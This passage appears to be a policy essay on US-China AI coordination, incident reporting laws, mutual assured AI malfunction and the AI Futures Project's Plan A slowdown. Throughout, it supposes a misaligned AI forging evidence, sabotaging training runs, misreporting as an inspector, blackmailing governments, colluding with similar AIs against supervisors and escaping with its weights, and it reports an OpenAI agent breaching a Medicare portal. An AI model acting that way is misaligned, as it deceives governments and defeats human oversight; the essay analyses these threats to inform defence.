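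The two sides can easily remember an unwritten promise differently. Bessent described this one as covering "any military decisions", but also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". If an AI chose the target for a small raid and no human checked its choice, American and Chinese officials could disagree in good faith about whether anyone had broken the promise. An AI trying to divide them would only have to publicise the raid.

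Meanwhile, the AI race between the United States and China continues. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" after the meeting but also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred abbreviation for super intelligence.

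*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes modest talks in which experts from both countries would exchange good practice on shared technical dangers, such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI, and leave chip exports off the agenda. The talks wouldn't bind either government, but each would have a few people on the other side to ask about a strange incident. The talks would help little when a government feared losing the AI race, which is when an AI's offer would be most tempting.

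### Who hears about an incident

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading American developers, took a common position on 5 December 2026. They had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, and The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both to pause this research. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

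So close rivals can coordinate on a narrow problem, at least when the same agency is pressuring both. A pause would have been harder, because other developers could have continued. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who opposes slowing the research, argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. An AI that found one of these weaknesses could offer it to a government that had made no promises. The ability to read a rival's secret messages is worth most to whoever has it alone, like the bonus in the earlier example with two states.

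Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 1,000 people at AI companies had signed a petition for the government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate any slowdown with other governments. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

Other information has moved slowly. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government of Australia, a US ally, didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Such delays give a misaligned AI true information it can use to divide people, which is better for that purpose than a forgery. If a misaligned AI had told Australia about the breach in July, Australian officials could have confirmed the story and concluded that the AI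 was more honest with them than its maker.

American states have begun to set deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident from January 2027, while California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, allows 15 days. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 takes 29 days to go from publishing its weights to a drone strike. Waiting until the deadline to report could use up about half of that time in California and a tenth in New York.

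Under both laws, the reports go to state authorities. California exempts the reports from public-records requests and plans to publish only anonymised yearly summaries, although its officials may share reports with the federal government. Neither law requires a developer to warn its competitors or a foreign government. The Medicare breach might not have counted in California, because the state's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and increased risks of catastrophe.

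Companies are more willing to report embarrassing incidents if the reports are kept secret, but secrecy also makes patterns harder to notice. If one AI made similar offers to employees at three companies, each company might report a single odd event, and only somebody who saw all three reports could tell they were connected. A regulator could reduce this problem by quickly sending every developer a short warning that doesn't name the company involved. The regulator would still need an arrangement with foreign regulators to catch an AI that approached one company in California and another in Beijing.

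### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way for rivals to restrain each other without much trust. They argue that a major power would see a rival's monopoly on superintelligence as a threat to its survival, and would sabotage any attempt to get one. It might start with covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Because each side expects this, neither should try. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction and think it already roughly describes the great powers' position. They suggest making it safer by having governments explain in advance how they would respond to a threat, and by building data centres far from cities.

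The threat could also deter a government from becoming a host state. It works like the penalty for accepting in the example with two states. It may be more believable than the threat of sanctions, because a country that destroys a dangerous project protects itself. But it requires a target, and no single attack would stop an AI that had published its weights and was running in ordinary data centres in a dozen countries.

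An AI trying to turn rivals against each other could plant false evidence of a secret project, or damage a training run and let the victim blame a rival. Sabotage might be easier, because a government that already expects it from a rival may not look for another culprit.

Suppose American analysts think there is a 5% chance that China is secretly trying to build superintelligence. Their warning system would raise an alarm 90% of the time if China were trying, and 2% of the time if it weren't. After an alarm, they should put the chance at about 70%. If an AI raises the rate of false alarms from 2% to 20%, the correct figure after an alarm falls to about 19%. Analysts who don't know about the AI will still put the chance at 70%, and their government may attack an innocent rival. Analysts who do know will hesitate even when the alarm is correct, so the threat of sabotage will be a weaker deterrent.

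An AI that advised both sides could do similar damage by telling each that the other was weeks from success. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes letting AIs inspect data centres. An AI would examine the code and report only whether the code broke the rules, so neither country would have to reveal its secrets. A misaligned inspector could accuse an honest project or clear a dangerous one, and people could not check its report without seeing the secrets that the inspection was designed to protect.

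The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't see each other's progress clearly enough. A government that watched chips and data centres might miss a better training method, or mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information. They propose that governments watch for projects that hand AI research over to large numbers of AIs, which they think would be hard to hide from spies. Their reply is fairly convincing about hidden projects, but it doesn't help much with forged ones, since spies can steal documents that an AI has planted for them.

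Kokotajlo told Lawfare that two countries firing missiles at each other's data centres could start a third world war. He would still keep a threat of destruction, but as part of an agreement.

### Plan A

Plan A, the slowdown agreement that the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026, would prohibit an intelligence explosion, in which AIs take over AI research and improve each other faster and faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the United States and China could make this deal while expecting each other to cheat. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

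Data centres that serve customers would stay private, while those that train new models would publish their work and host auditors from the United States, China and perhaps countries such as Singapore and Switzerland. Open research would let companies in several countries catch up, so no government would have a monopoly.

If the deal collapsed, each side could use kill switches to destroy the data centres built since it began. Kokotajlo admits that somebody might sabotage the switches. As a fallback, the United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada. Each country could then easily seize the other's computers in a crisis, so each would probably destroy its own before the other could take them.

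Under Plan A, an AI would have less to offer governments. Its secret knowledge of how to train better models would be of little use to a government that can read the latest methods for free, and countries at similar levels of AI development have less reason to be desperate. An AI would also find it harder to forge evidence of cheating, because it would have to fool several countries' auditors. If it had an independent 30% chance of fooling each of four countries' auditors, it would have less than a 1% chance of fooling all of them.

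That calculation fails if the auditors all rely on the same AI. The data centres would publish far more than people could read, so auditors would need AIs to search it, as Wijk and colleagues did after the Hugging Face break-in. If all four teams used the same misaligned model, it would have to deceive them only once. Under Plan A, AIs from different companies and countries would instead watch each other and report anything suspicious to humans. But open research could make those AIs more alike by letting every company copy the same training methods, and similar AIs may find it easier to cooperate against their supervisors.

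Plan A also relies on AI advisers for political support. Astral Codex Ten describes a hope that trustworthy AIs will convince voters and politicians that the recommended policies will go well. A misaligned adviser could use that trust to persuade both Americans and the Chinese that the other side was cheating. Open records would let each government check such a claim, as long as someone other than the adviser could interpret them.

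A government that cheated by hiding some of its chips and running an AI on them would also expose itself to blackmail by that AI. The AI could threaten to tell the other side about the chips, or offer to help conceal them in return for more.

If an AI escapes, the plan is to be ready to trade with it rather than treat it only as an enemy, because a reasonable offer might prevent a desperate attack. But the United States and China would need to negotiate together, or the AI could use one country's offer to get a better one from the other.

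### Objections to Plan A

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger doesn't settle who should have more power. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Washington would have to value Beijing's cooperation more than the lead it gave up, as in the earlier example where the stronger state paid the weaker one to refuse the AI.

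Astral Codex Ten answers that AI would make both countries so much richer, even under the slowdown, that each could be better off. Kokotajlo now also thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first. Chinese developers build heavily on American research, so he expects an American slowdown to slow them too. The United States could then begin without China's consent, and an AI would have no joint negotiations to disrupt at that stage.

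One reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement argued that each country could always gain by secretly building a slightly better AI than the treaty allowed. Someone replied that countries sometimes keep promises for the sake of honour. The first reader accepted this, but noted that the treaty would then depend on more than fear of AI.

Another reader imagined an Indian company publishing too little about a new training method. In this scenario, American regulators have a staff of 200 and are also dealing with complaints about bias and harm to fish. By the time they investigate, companies elsewhere have copied the method, and a test then suggests that it makes AIs more likely to scheme. The people in this story would quarrel without an AI's help, but an AI could make matters worse by burying the important complaint under thousands of plausible ones. According to another participant,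 Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project has accepted that slowing research would depend heavily on regulators, and not on openness alone.

Some critics would rather keep dangerous discoveries secret, with Chinese and American researchers working inside each other's labs. One participant replied that both governments would then know about any very efficient method and could each use it in secret. Each would have to guess whether the other was doing so, and an AI could exploit that doubt with a single forged report. Open publication removes the secrecy around the method but gives it to everyone, including whoever controls the hidden chips. *Additional research for Plan A* leaves open how dangerous those chips would be and reports that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects.

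Tom Davidson worries that the computers built during a slowdown would be "dry tinder" if the deal failed. Kokotajlo estimates that 100 times as much computing power would make AI research about ten times faster, so a dangerous advance might take one month instead of ten. He offers the kill switches as a reply to Davidson's worry. They would limit the damage if an AI tricked one side into believing that the other had cheated, since the countries would lose computers instead of cities. But they would also give an AI with its own computers a reason to attempt the trick, because its human opponents would then destroy most of their own computing power.

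The people who proposed the plan give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen. After the Hugging Face break-in, he raised his estimate of the chance that governments would adopt the plan from 15% to 18%. Everybody soon knew whose agents were responsible for that break-in, but an incident that American and Chinese investigators blamed on each other could easily have lowered his estimate.
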